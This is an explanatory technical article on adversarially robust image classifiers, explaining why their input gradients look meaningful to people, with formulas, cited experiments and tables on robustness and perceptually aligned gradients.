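# Perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially robust networks

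## What is a robust network, and what does its gradient show?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a category, such as "dog" or "cat". For more than a decade, researchers have known how to fool classifiers by altering a picture so slightly that people see no difference. Training a classifier on pictures altered this way can make it robust, meaning much harder to fool, though attacks can still succeed. Alterations that fool an ordinary classifier look like static, but those that fool a robust one tend to look meaningful if they are allowed to be large enough, so that a dog begins to turn into a cat. Attackers use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel, and in robust classifiers its direction makes sense to people. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients.

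### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A computer represents a colour picture as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Researchers usually scale each number to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers. The usual size for ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

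A neural network classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, which depend on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters (written θ). The output is one score per class, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and 1% gives 4.6. The training program calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. A network trained this way is called a standard network.

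The same calculus applies to a picture x with correct label y. With the parameters θ held fixed, the input gradient ∇ₓL shows how much the loss L(θ, x, y) would change if each number in the picture rose slightly on its own. The gradient has one entry for each of these numbers, so a researcher can display it as a picture too.

An attacker can also use the gradient. If they change each input value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With 150,528 entries, that sum can be large even when every entry is tiny.

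### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, by optimization, so that the network misclassifies it. The attacker works within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. One big step along the gradient is the crudest method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many small steps, a method called projected gradient descent:

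$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k steps and η is the step size. If a step takes the picture outside the budget, the projection P moves it back to the nearest point inside. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100/255 and the budget lets it change by at most 8/255. If a step pushes the value to 110/255, the projection returns it to 108/255. The attack then recalculates the gradient at the new picture and steps again.

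The loss has many separate peaks inside the budget, so an attack of this kind could stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which made projected gradient descent the natural attack to train against.

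The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which raises the loss of the correct class and accepts whatever wrong class results. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and steps the other way, lowering the loss computed as if t were the correct class. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used both kinds in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Their pictures came from nine animal categories, so each picture gave one untargeted attack and eight targeted ones.

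### Two ways to measure a change

Whether a budget is small depends on the norm used to measure the change. The l∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to thousands of dimensions.

If an attacker changes each of a picture's D values by the full l∞ budget ε, the squared changes add up to Dε², so the largest l2 distance the budget allows is ε√D. The usual l∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, and each picture has 3,072 values, so the limit is about 1.7. For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255 and each picture has 150,528 values, so the limit is about 6.1.

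These distances are short compared with those between real pictures. Gaziv and colleagues report that two 224 by 224 pictures can be at most about 388 apart, when one is all black and the other all white, and that two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. An attack at 4/255 therefore moves a picture less than a twentieth of that typical distance.

An l2 budget does not convert as neatly to an l∞ budget. An l2 budget of 3, common in training on ImageNet, allows a change of about 2/255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. But the attacker can also use all of it to change nine values from 0 to 1, which an l∞ budget of 4/255 forbids. Robustness under one norm therefore guarantees little about robustness under the other, and a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its norm and ε.

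### Training against the attacker

A robust network is a classifier that engineers have trained or built so that small input changes rarely alter its answer. The main method is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

S is the set of changes that the budget allows, and 𝔼 is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked picture x + δ with its original label. Each parameter update makes the old attacks out of date, so the program computes new ones for the next batch of pictures.

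Adversarial training with seven attack steps per picture, a common setting, needs about eight times the usual computation per update. Gaziv and colleagues trained each of their ImageNet networks for about eight days on four high-end graphics processors.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change within the budget. Nobody can check every possible change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the pictures that are still classified correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might lower the figure. They also give the example of a standard network that classified 94.78% of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

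Weak attacks have repeatedly misled researchers into thinking networks were robust. One cause is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the input gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions, so a network that is not robust can look robust.

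*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not flatten when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

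Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost much less, going from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack is now the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence.

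Scores have risen considerably since. The best CIFAR-10 result listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) is 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, from a network that classifies 93.6% of untouched pictures correctly. On ImageNet at 4/255, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a network with 62.3% robust accuracy and 79.7% on untouched pictures. Robustness still lowers ordinary accuracy, by an average of 7.6 points in Bunzel's comparison of robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with standard networks of the same or a similar design.

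### What the gradients turned out to show

Adversarial training optimizes a network only to keep its answers steady, with no explicit requirement for what its gradient should look like. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the input gradients of standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. The gradients were processed only by clipping extreme values and rescaling. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients traced edges and other parts of the picture that matter to people. Until then, researchers had needed elaborate extra techniques to get anything this legible from a network's gradients.

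In their second experiment, they ran an untargeted attack on test pictures, following the gradient without aiming for a particular class, with a budget far larger than the one used in training. The attack's l2 budget was 40 on the animal pictures, where the networks had trained with 1, and 4.7 on CIFAR-10, where they had trained with 0.314. Against standard networks, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original, while against robust networks it often looked like a picture of another class. Blending the original and the attacked picture in varying proportions gave a plausible gradual change from one class to the other.

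An l2 change of 40 is nearly a third of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues noted that changes this large can truly change a picture's class. The experiment is good evidence about the direction in which a robust network's gradient leads, but because the changes are so large, it gives little evidence about whether a person would notice anything at the small budgets used to measure robust accuracy. It is also evidence against the worry that the networks owe their robustness to vanishing or useless gradients, since following such gradients would not have led to recognizable animals.

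Tsipras and colleagues credit a similar earlier finding to Ross and Doshi-Velez, who trained networks with a penalty on the input gradient. When they ran targeted attacks on these networks, the altered images of digits and written characters resembled the target class.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the observation into a way of making pictures. To produce a picture of class y they drew a blurry random seed x₀, with colours and layout typical of that class, and solved

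$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

This is a targeted attack with a large budget that starts from an image containing no object. On ImageNet, the attack ran for 60 steps with a budget of 40 on a network trained with an l2 budget of 3. The resulting images were varied and recognizable, even though the network classified only 45% of ordinary test images correctly. The same procedure filled in missing patches, sharpened small images and turned sketches into images resembling photographs.

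Santurkar and colleagues' method got an Inception Score of 259.0 on ImageNet, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures with confidence. On a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones statistically, where lower is better, the method did much worse than BigGAN, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained that the gap arises because their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often carry over to other classifiers, including the one that calculates the Inception Score. A high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures look right to people.

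They also trained a network to tell horses from zebras, this time with an l∞ budget, and tried to use it to turn zebras into horses. This did not work as they expected, apparently because the network had learned to associate horses with blue sky. A robust network's gradient reflects whatever the network relies on, so it looks sensible to people only where they rely on the same things.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) introduced the term in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They define a network as having perceptually aligned gradients if repeated gradient steps that raise the score of a target class produce a picture that resembles that class to a human viewer. In a standard network, the same steps only add noise. They also found the property in networks made robust by averaging over random noise, and took this as support for a conjecture from the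 earlier papers that it may belong to robust classifiers in general. Their definition describes the result of many gradient steps, whereas Tsipras and colleagues' gradient pictures show a single step. Researchers use the term for both.

Researchers have since put perceptually aligned gradients to practical use. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes training a robust classifier so that its gradients can steer generated images towards a chosen class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) bases its measure of distance between images on adversarially trained networks because their gradients are perceptually aligned. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the alignment peaks at an intermediate level of robustness. There are several competing explanations for why the alignment arises.

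### Two questions that follow

The first question is whether the remaining errors are all real mistakes. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey still fails on about a quarter of the test pictures under attack, and robust accuracy counts each of these as a mistake because the label stays the same. But the network has clearly erred only if people still see, say, a dog where the label says dog. If the attack has made the dog look to them like a cat, or like nothing in particular, the label is no longer right. We can't tell which is the case from the pictures that Tsipras and colleagues published, because they were made with attack budgets many times larger.

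The other question is whether robust networks are better models of primate vision. Neuroscientists already use networks to predict how the visual system responds to pictures, but tiny changes to a picture easily fool standard networks, which has long counted against them as models. A network that changes its answer when people change theirs would be a stronger candidate. For some years the case for robust networks rested mostly on how the pictures looked to the researchers themselves, and the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) said that claims of alignment with human perception would need tests on human subjects. Several groups have since run such tests, and others have recorded from the brains of monkeys. Reznik and colleagues (November 2026) argue that the earlier tests left open whether robust networks and people draw the boundaries between categories in the same places,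 because a change that alters the answers of both may reflect only a partial match between the two. In their experiment, the boundaries of current robust networks were far from the human ones.

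## Why do the gradients of robust networks look meaningful?

Researchers have offered four explanations for why training a network only to keep its predictions stable under small input changes also makes its gradients look meaningful to people. The explanations overlap considerably, and the later ones mostly try to fill gaps in the earlier ones.

### Unreliable features drop out

The paper in which Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients also contains the simplest account of them, a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number in the input equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time. After it come 10,000 weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times y. (Tsipras and colleagues keep the sizes general. These values make the arithmetic easy.)

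A single weak feature is nearly useless because its sign matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03y, so the average has the wrong sign only when it deviates from its mean toward zero by more than three standard deviations. The average is therefore about 99.9% accurate, compared with 95% for the strong feature. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so it produces a classifier that relies mostly on the weak features.

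Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06, an l∞ budget. This is small next to the weak features' natural spread of 1, but the attacker can push all 10,000 of them against the label at once. Their average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The same attack can only shrink the strong feature's magnitude from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same. A classifier that uses only this feature stays 95% accurate under any l∞ budget below 1.

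Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier here can be both very accurate on untouched inputs and robust to the attack. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones looks exactly like an input from the opposite class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A very accurate classifier must get the second input right, so it gets the attacked one wrong. A classifier with error rate δ on untouched inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one that is 99% accurate can't exceed 19%. They also prove that adversarial training finds the robust solution here. If the weak features are slightly stronger (a mean of 0.04 instead of 0.03), a standard linear classifier gets above 99% on untouched inputs and below 1% under attack, while an adversarially trained one gets 95% on both.

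A linear classifier's input gradient is its weight vector. The averaging classifier's gradient has 10,000 tiny equal entries and a zero for the strong feature, while the robust classifier's gradient points along the strong feature. An attacker who follows the robust gradient can change the prediction only by moving that feature from 1 past 0, which alters the actual evidence for the class.

The same pattern appears in real data simple enough for a linear classifier. Tsipras and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas robust training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also got a robust classifier without training on adversarial examples, by running standard training on only the well-correlated pixels. Adding more pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

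The toy problem helps explain why noise disappears from the gradient, but it leaves open why the surviving features should be ones that people use. Tsipras and colleagues answer that the attacker's budget is designed to contain changes that people ignore, so a network trained against those changes learns to ignore them too. I think this is right, but it doesn't show that the network uses the same features as people. A network can be as insensitive to faint static as people are and still rely on something people would not, such as the blue sky behind the horses.

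### Predictive patterns that people can't see

The toy problem was designed to contain weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain them too. They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of ±1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes each picture, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this stricter test.

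In their main experiment, they pick a random target class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They use a small targeted attack to alter the picture until a standard network classifies it as "cat", then label it "cat". They train a new network from scratch on these altered pictures, nearly all of which look mislabeled to a person, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

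In a harsher version, the target depends on the original class, so every dog, for example, is labeled "horse". The visible features are therefore misleading, and a network that learned to recognize dogs by their ears would call real dogs horses and score below chance. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

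| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (2019) | ImageNet, broad classes (2019) | CIFAR-10 (2026 replication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Attacked towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Attacked towards a fixed class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The new networks can only have learned from the attacks, so the attacks must have carried patterns that also occur in real cats and horses. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version the attack also adds a trace of robust target-class features, but this leak had only a small effect. The fixed version leaves less room for such a leak, because its robust features would lead a network to the wrong class.

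If this is correct, the apparent noise in a standard network's gradient accurately reflects what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an interpretability technique that makes this gradient look sensible hides predictive patterns the network relies on. Getting a gradient that is both readable and faithful requires changing the network itself. Adversarial training does this by penalizing reliance on the faint patterns.

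Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples could have other causes too. Preetum Nakkiran had built attacks that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network learns nothing from them. Crawford and colleagues call these attacks adversarial bugs. When they relabelled pictures attacked this way, the new networks scored 11.3% in the random version and 7.8% in the fixed one. To measure how common these bugs are, they trained four more networks for each network under attack, from different random starting points, and checked how far the four networks' average output moved when the attack altered the picture. They scaled this by the usual difference between real pictures of the two classes. A value below 0.1 suggests that the attack exploited a quirk of one network.

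On a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of the successful attacks at 3/255 fell below that line, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. The quirks of an adversarially trained network still mattered at much larger attack sizes, with 37% of the successful attacks below the line at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. So at the usual budget of 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on this robust network changed little of the evidence that its sister networks share. This gives reason to doubt that every such attack adds something meaningful, although the test compares networks with each other and involves no people.

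Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a more basic objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. If non-robust features were as real as ears and fur, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them with any training method. Li and colleagues found that these features, which had come from supervised classifiers, were useful to other supervised classifiers but of little use to methods that learn from pictures without labels. On this reading, non-robust features are shortcuts that suit supervised training.

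They also questioned the other half of Ilyas and colleagues' case, a "robustified" training set. For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated picture until a robust network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. Standard training on the altered pictures gave a network with some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, its robust accuracy at 3/255 was 42.2%, against 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough.

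Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently. When they used the partly robust network to build another training set by the same recipe, the pictures resembled those made with a standard network. The partly robust network had apparently reassembled non-robust features from pictures meant to contain only robust ones. They conclude that a feature depends on how a network processes a picture as well as on the picture itself, so a data set can't force a network to use robust features. This dispute matters less for the question of gradients than it might seem, because both sides accept that standard classifiers use patterns people can't see. They disagree over whether those patterns come from the pictures or from the training.

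Neither experiment says which way a robust gradient should point. For that, Ilyas and colleagues solved an idealized case. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies. The best classifier answers with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. Dividing by the variance magnifies any feature that varies little. Against an attacker with an l2 budget, the best robust classifier acts as if the covariance were

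$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all features alike, and λ shrinks as the budget grows. Ilyas and colleagues prove this for budgets up to some limit.

Suppose there are two features. The first has class means of ±1 and variance 1, and the second has class means of ±0.1 and variance 0.01. Both separate the classes equally well, because each mean lies one standard deviation from zero. The line joining the class centres has direction (1, 0.1), but the standard gradient has direction (1, 10), 79 degrees away. With λ = 1, the formula turns the variances into about 2.62 and 1.11. The gradient becomes proportional to (0.38, 0.09), which is within 8 degrees of the line, so following it moves a point almost straight towards the other class. This is the closest the 2019 work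 comes to explaining why an attacked image of a dog should turn into one of a cat. However, moving towards the average of the other class is only a stand-in for looking like a cat, and the general theorem covers the worst case over all positions of the centres.

### Gradients that stay among plausible pictures

Photographs do not form bell-shaped clouds. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), asked what the gradient of the best possible classifier would look like for any data at all. This Bayes-optimal classifier knows how probable each picture x is within each class, written p(x | i), and computes the true probability of class i from that. If all classes are equally common,

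$$\log p(i\mid x) = \log p(x\mid i) - \log \sum_j p(x\mid j)$$

To differentiate the second term, use the fact that the gradient of any p equals p times the gradient of log p. Each class then enters with a weight equal to its probability given the picture:

$$\nabla_x \log p(i\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j)$$

With only dogs and cats, this simplifies to

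$$\nabla_x \log p(\text{dog}\mid x) = p(\text{cat}\mid x)\,\big[\nabla_x \log p(x\mid \text{dog}) - \nabla_x \log p(x\mid \text{cat})\big]$$

The gradient of a log density is the direction in which a picture becomes more typical. The gradient of the best dog-versus-cat classifier is therefore the direction that makes a picture more typical of dogs, minus the direction that makes it more typical of cats. If lawns are equally common behind both animals, the grass contributes equally to both terms and cancels. Srinivas and colleagues call the part that remains the signal and the part that cancels the distractor.

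The derivation fits the familiar idea that nearly all possible grids of 3,072 numbers look like static, while realistic pictures lie on a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. A small change to a picture can move it along this surface to another plausible picture, or off the surface towards static. Each log-density gradient points along the surface, so any combination of them does too.

Srinivas and colleagues then connect this to robustness. A network's gradient has a part along the surface and a part off it. If you add tiny random noise to a picture, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The share of that change due to off-surface noise equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. So a network is relatively insensitive to off-surface noise, which they call off-manifold robustness, exactly when its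 gradient runs mostly along the surface. Since this is a mathematical identity, the explanation for why robust networks have this property still has to come from how they are trained.

Their argument about training is informal. One method adds a penalty on the size of the gradient to the usual loss. Because the gradient's on-surface and off-surface parts are at right angles, the penalty splits into a separate term for each. The network needs on-surface sensitivity to tell dogs from cats, so reducing it lowers accuracy. It doesn't need off-surface sensitivity on real pictures, so training can reduce that with almost no loss of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust training works this way, and support the claim with experiments.

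To run these tests, they had to replace visual impressions with a number. They compared each network's input gradient with the log-density gradient from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. If D(x, σ) is the generator's cleaned-up version of a picture x with noise of strength σ, the log-density gradient is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how two images activate an older image classifier and agrees well with human judgements. They also estimated the surface on CIFAR-10, using a network that compresses each picture to 128 numbers and rebuilds it.

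They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with several methods, including a gradient penalty, random noise and l2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. The methods gave similar curves, with three regimes:

- Weak robustness. The networks are accurate but more sensitive to off-surface noise than to changes along the surface, and their gradients look noisy.
- Bayes-aligned robustness. Off-surface sensitivity has fallen below on-surface sensitivity, which has hardly changed. Accuracy is still good, and the gradients are most similar to the diffusion model's.
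- Excessive robustness. On-surface sensitivity falls as well. Accuracy drops steeply with it, and so does the similarity.

On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, similarity also rose and then fell. At full size, Srinivas and colleagues saw only the rise, but there they used pretrained robust networks and trained no excessively robust ones. They also made pictures with a handwritten digit next to an irrelevant letter "A". A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

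The weak point is the step from "along the surface" to "meaningful to people", which Srinivas and colleagues state as a hypothesis. In the toy problem, each weak feature has mean ±0.03 and the two log-density gradients differ by 0.06, so the Bayes-optimal classifier uses all 10,000 weak features and is not robust. All of these features help predict the class, so the formula includes them all in the gradient. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, the ideal classifier for photographs would use them too. The 2023 account avoids this problem by defining the ideal classifier on slightly noisy data, which should hide many of the faint patterns. That choice is reasonable, but it builds in some of the preference for visible features that the account sets out to explain.

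Another difficulty is that attacks can stay on the manifold of realistic pictures. As *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* points out, researchers have used image generators to find adversarial examples that are plausible pictures. Off-manifold robustness does not protect against these, so a gradient that stays among realistic pictures can still lead to one that people classify differently from the network.

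### A classifier as a hidden image generator

The comparison with a diffusion model suggests a stronger idea, that a robust classifier contains a rough image generator. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read one out of any classifier. Write f_y(x) for the network's score for class y, and define

$$p_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\exp f_y(x)}{Z}, \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp f_y(x)$$

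E(x) is the energy, which is low for pictures that the model treats as plausible. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, but it is the same for every picture, so it drops out of the gradient. The gradient of the "dog" score is then exactly the log-density gradient for dogs under the network's implicit model, and following it is a crude way to draw a dog.

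This holds for standard networks too, and their gradients look like static, so something more has to explain the difference. Add any amount c(x) to all of a network's class scores at once. The class probabilities don't change, because the extra factor cancels, but the energy falls by c(x). Ordinary training only looks at the class probabilities, so it leaves the energy almost unconstrained, and a network can classify photographs very well while its implicit model of photographs is nonsense. (The excess of noise-like pictures that standard networks accept as members of a class, which Salvatore and colleagues study geometrically, is a closely related fault.)

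Adversarial training constrains the energy E(x), which is lower for pictures the network rates as more plausible. The cross-entropy loss equals −f_y(x) − E(x), so an attacker can raise the loss either by lowering the score of the correct class or by finding a picture with lower energy. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that untargeted attacks produce pictures that the network rates as much more plausible than the originals, while targeted attacks produce less plausible ones. Training on the attacked pictures then corrects the network's response to them. Grathwohl and colleagues had noted that people train energy-based models in much the same way, by following the gradient to an input that strongly activates some output and then adjusting the weights to weaken that response.

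Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, concluded that adversarial training flattens the energy around real pictures. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, found that attacked pictures normally stay close in energy to their originals during training. This gap changes sharply when robustness on new pictures starts to fall. Methods that improve robustness also tend to shrink the gap, even though nobody designed them to.

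If robustness and a good implicit model of images go together, training a network to model images should make it somewhat robust. Du and Mordatch (2019) reported this effect in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*. They trained an energy-based model on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and it did better than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under l∞ attacks larger than 13/255. I would give this result little weight, because the model classified only 49.6% of unperturbed images correctly and the test used a 20-step attack of a kind that later proved too weak for many defences.

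Newer evidence comes from using adversarial training to build image generators. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a robust classifier and adds a second task. The method moves unrelated images down the energy gradient until the network scores them as plausible, then trains the network to tell the results from real photographs. Ordinary adversarial training on the class labels continues alongside, and without it the energy's gradients exploded. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the network matches VAR-d16, a strong generator that builds pictures in successive steps, and beats well-known diffusion models, while still working as a robust classifier.

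This goes well beyond the 2019 horse and zebra images and shows that the link between robustness and image generation holds at a realistic scale. But the extra task matters. Mirza and colleagues' 2025 paper found that plain robust classifiers have to trade image quality against variety when used as generators. Yin and colleagues prove that even their own method learns only which pictures are plausible. At the optimum, every real picture has the same energy, so the energy doesn't show which pictures are more common. A robust classifier's gradient points towards realistic pictures without containing a full model of them.

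### How much robustness is best?

The four accounts differ on what happens as the training budget grows. In the Gaussian case, the gradient keeps moving closer to the line between the class centres. In the toy problem, any budget from 0.06 to 1 yields the same one-feature classifier, and beyond 1 the attacker can erase the strong feature as well. Real pictures have features of every strength in between, so a growing budget should first remove the invisible patterns and then start to remove faint but meaningful ones, such as whiskers or the texture of fur. This implies that gradients look most meaningful at some intermediate budget, but it doesn't determine which one.

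Only the off-manifold account directly predicts that alignment peaks. On this account, alignment should start to fall when the network measurably loses sensitivity to changes along the surface of realistic pictures, which is also when accuracy drops. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training should stop once a network is as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, and that benchmarks should not simply reward more robustness.

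The energy-based account has no comparable rule, but a recent result follows a similar pattern. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varied how much joint energy-based models learned to model pictures and how much to classify them, and compared the models with people on perceptual similarity, uncertainty, generalization and the features that drive their answers. Models that balanced the two aims matched people best. The study varied the mix of training goals rather than the attack budget, so it is more a parallel than a test. The LPIPS curves are also indirect evidence, since they compare networks with a diffusion model. Finding the budget that works best for changing human judgements requires experiments on people.

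## Do meaningful gradients and robustness always come together?

The explanations so far address why robust training leads to meaningful gradients. If the reverse were also true, engineers could make a network robust by training it to have meaningful gradients, without running any attacks. They could also check whether a defence works by looking at the gradients. Several groups have tested these ideas. In trained networks the two properties usually appear together, but some networks have recognizable gradients and very little robustness, and simple algebra shows that a robust network could have meaningless gradients.

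### From robustness to meaningful gradients

Kaur and colleagues wanted to know whether meaningful gradients are peculiar to adversarial training, so they studied a different defence, randomized smoothing. It starts with an ordinary network f and averages its output over many copies of the picture, each with different random noise of strength σ:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

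A small change to the picture barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the average can't move much. This gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If the smoothed network gives its top two classes the probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change with an l2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter its answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.53. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability.

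Kaur and colleagues compared a standard, an adversarially trained and a smoothed classifier on ImageNet, using targeted attacks with an l2 budget of 40, about 75 times the radius in the example above. The attacked pictures took on features of the target class for both robust classifiers but only became grainy for the standard one. With noise of σ = 0.25, the attack scattered bits of the target object across the picture, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object. Kaur and colleagues judged the results by eye, though they picked the starting pictures and target classes at random.

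Some of the effect comes from the averaging. SmoothGrad, an older visualization technique, averages a standard network's gradient over noisy copies of a picture, and the result looks sharper than the raw gradient. That average is the gradient of the smoothed network. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training isn't required, but not that every way of making a network robust would have the same effect.

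A network needs very little robustness to have perceptually aligned gradients. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with l∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and tested them with a ten-step attack.

| Training budget | Untouched pictures | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
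| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

A stronger attack would lower these figures further. Yet all four adversarially trained networks had gradients that visibly followed the picture, and attacks at 32/255 often made cats look like dogs and frogs look like deer. The network trained at 1/255 had these properties with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy at the usual budget was under 5%. So recognizable gradients show that a network has some robustness at some scale, but they are a poor guide to how much.

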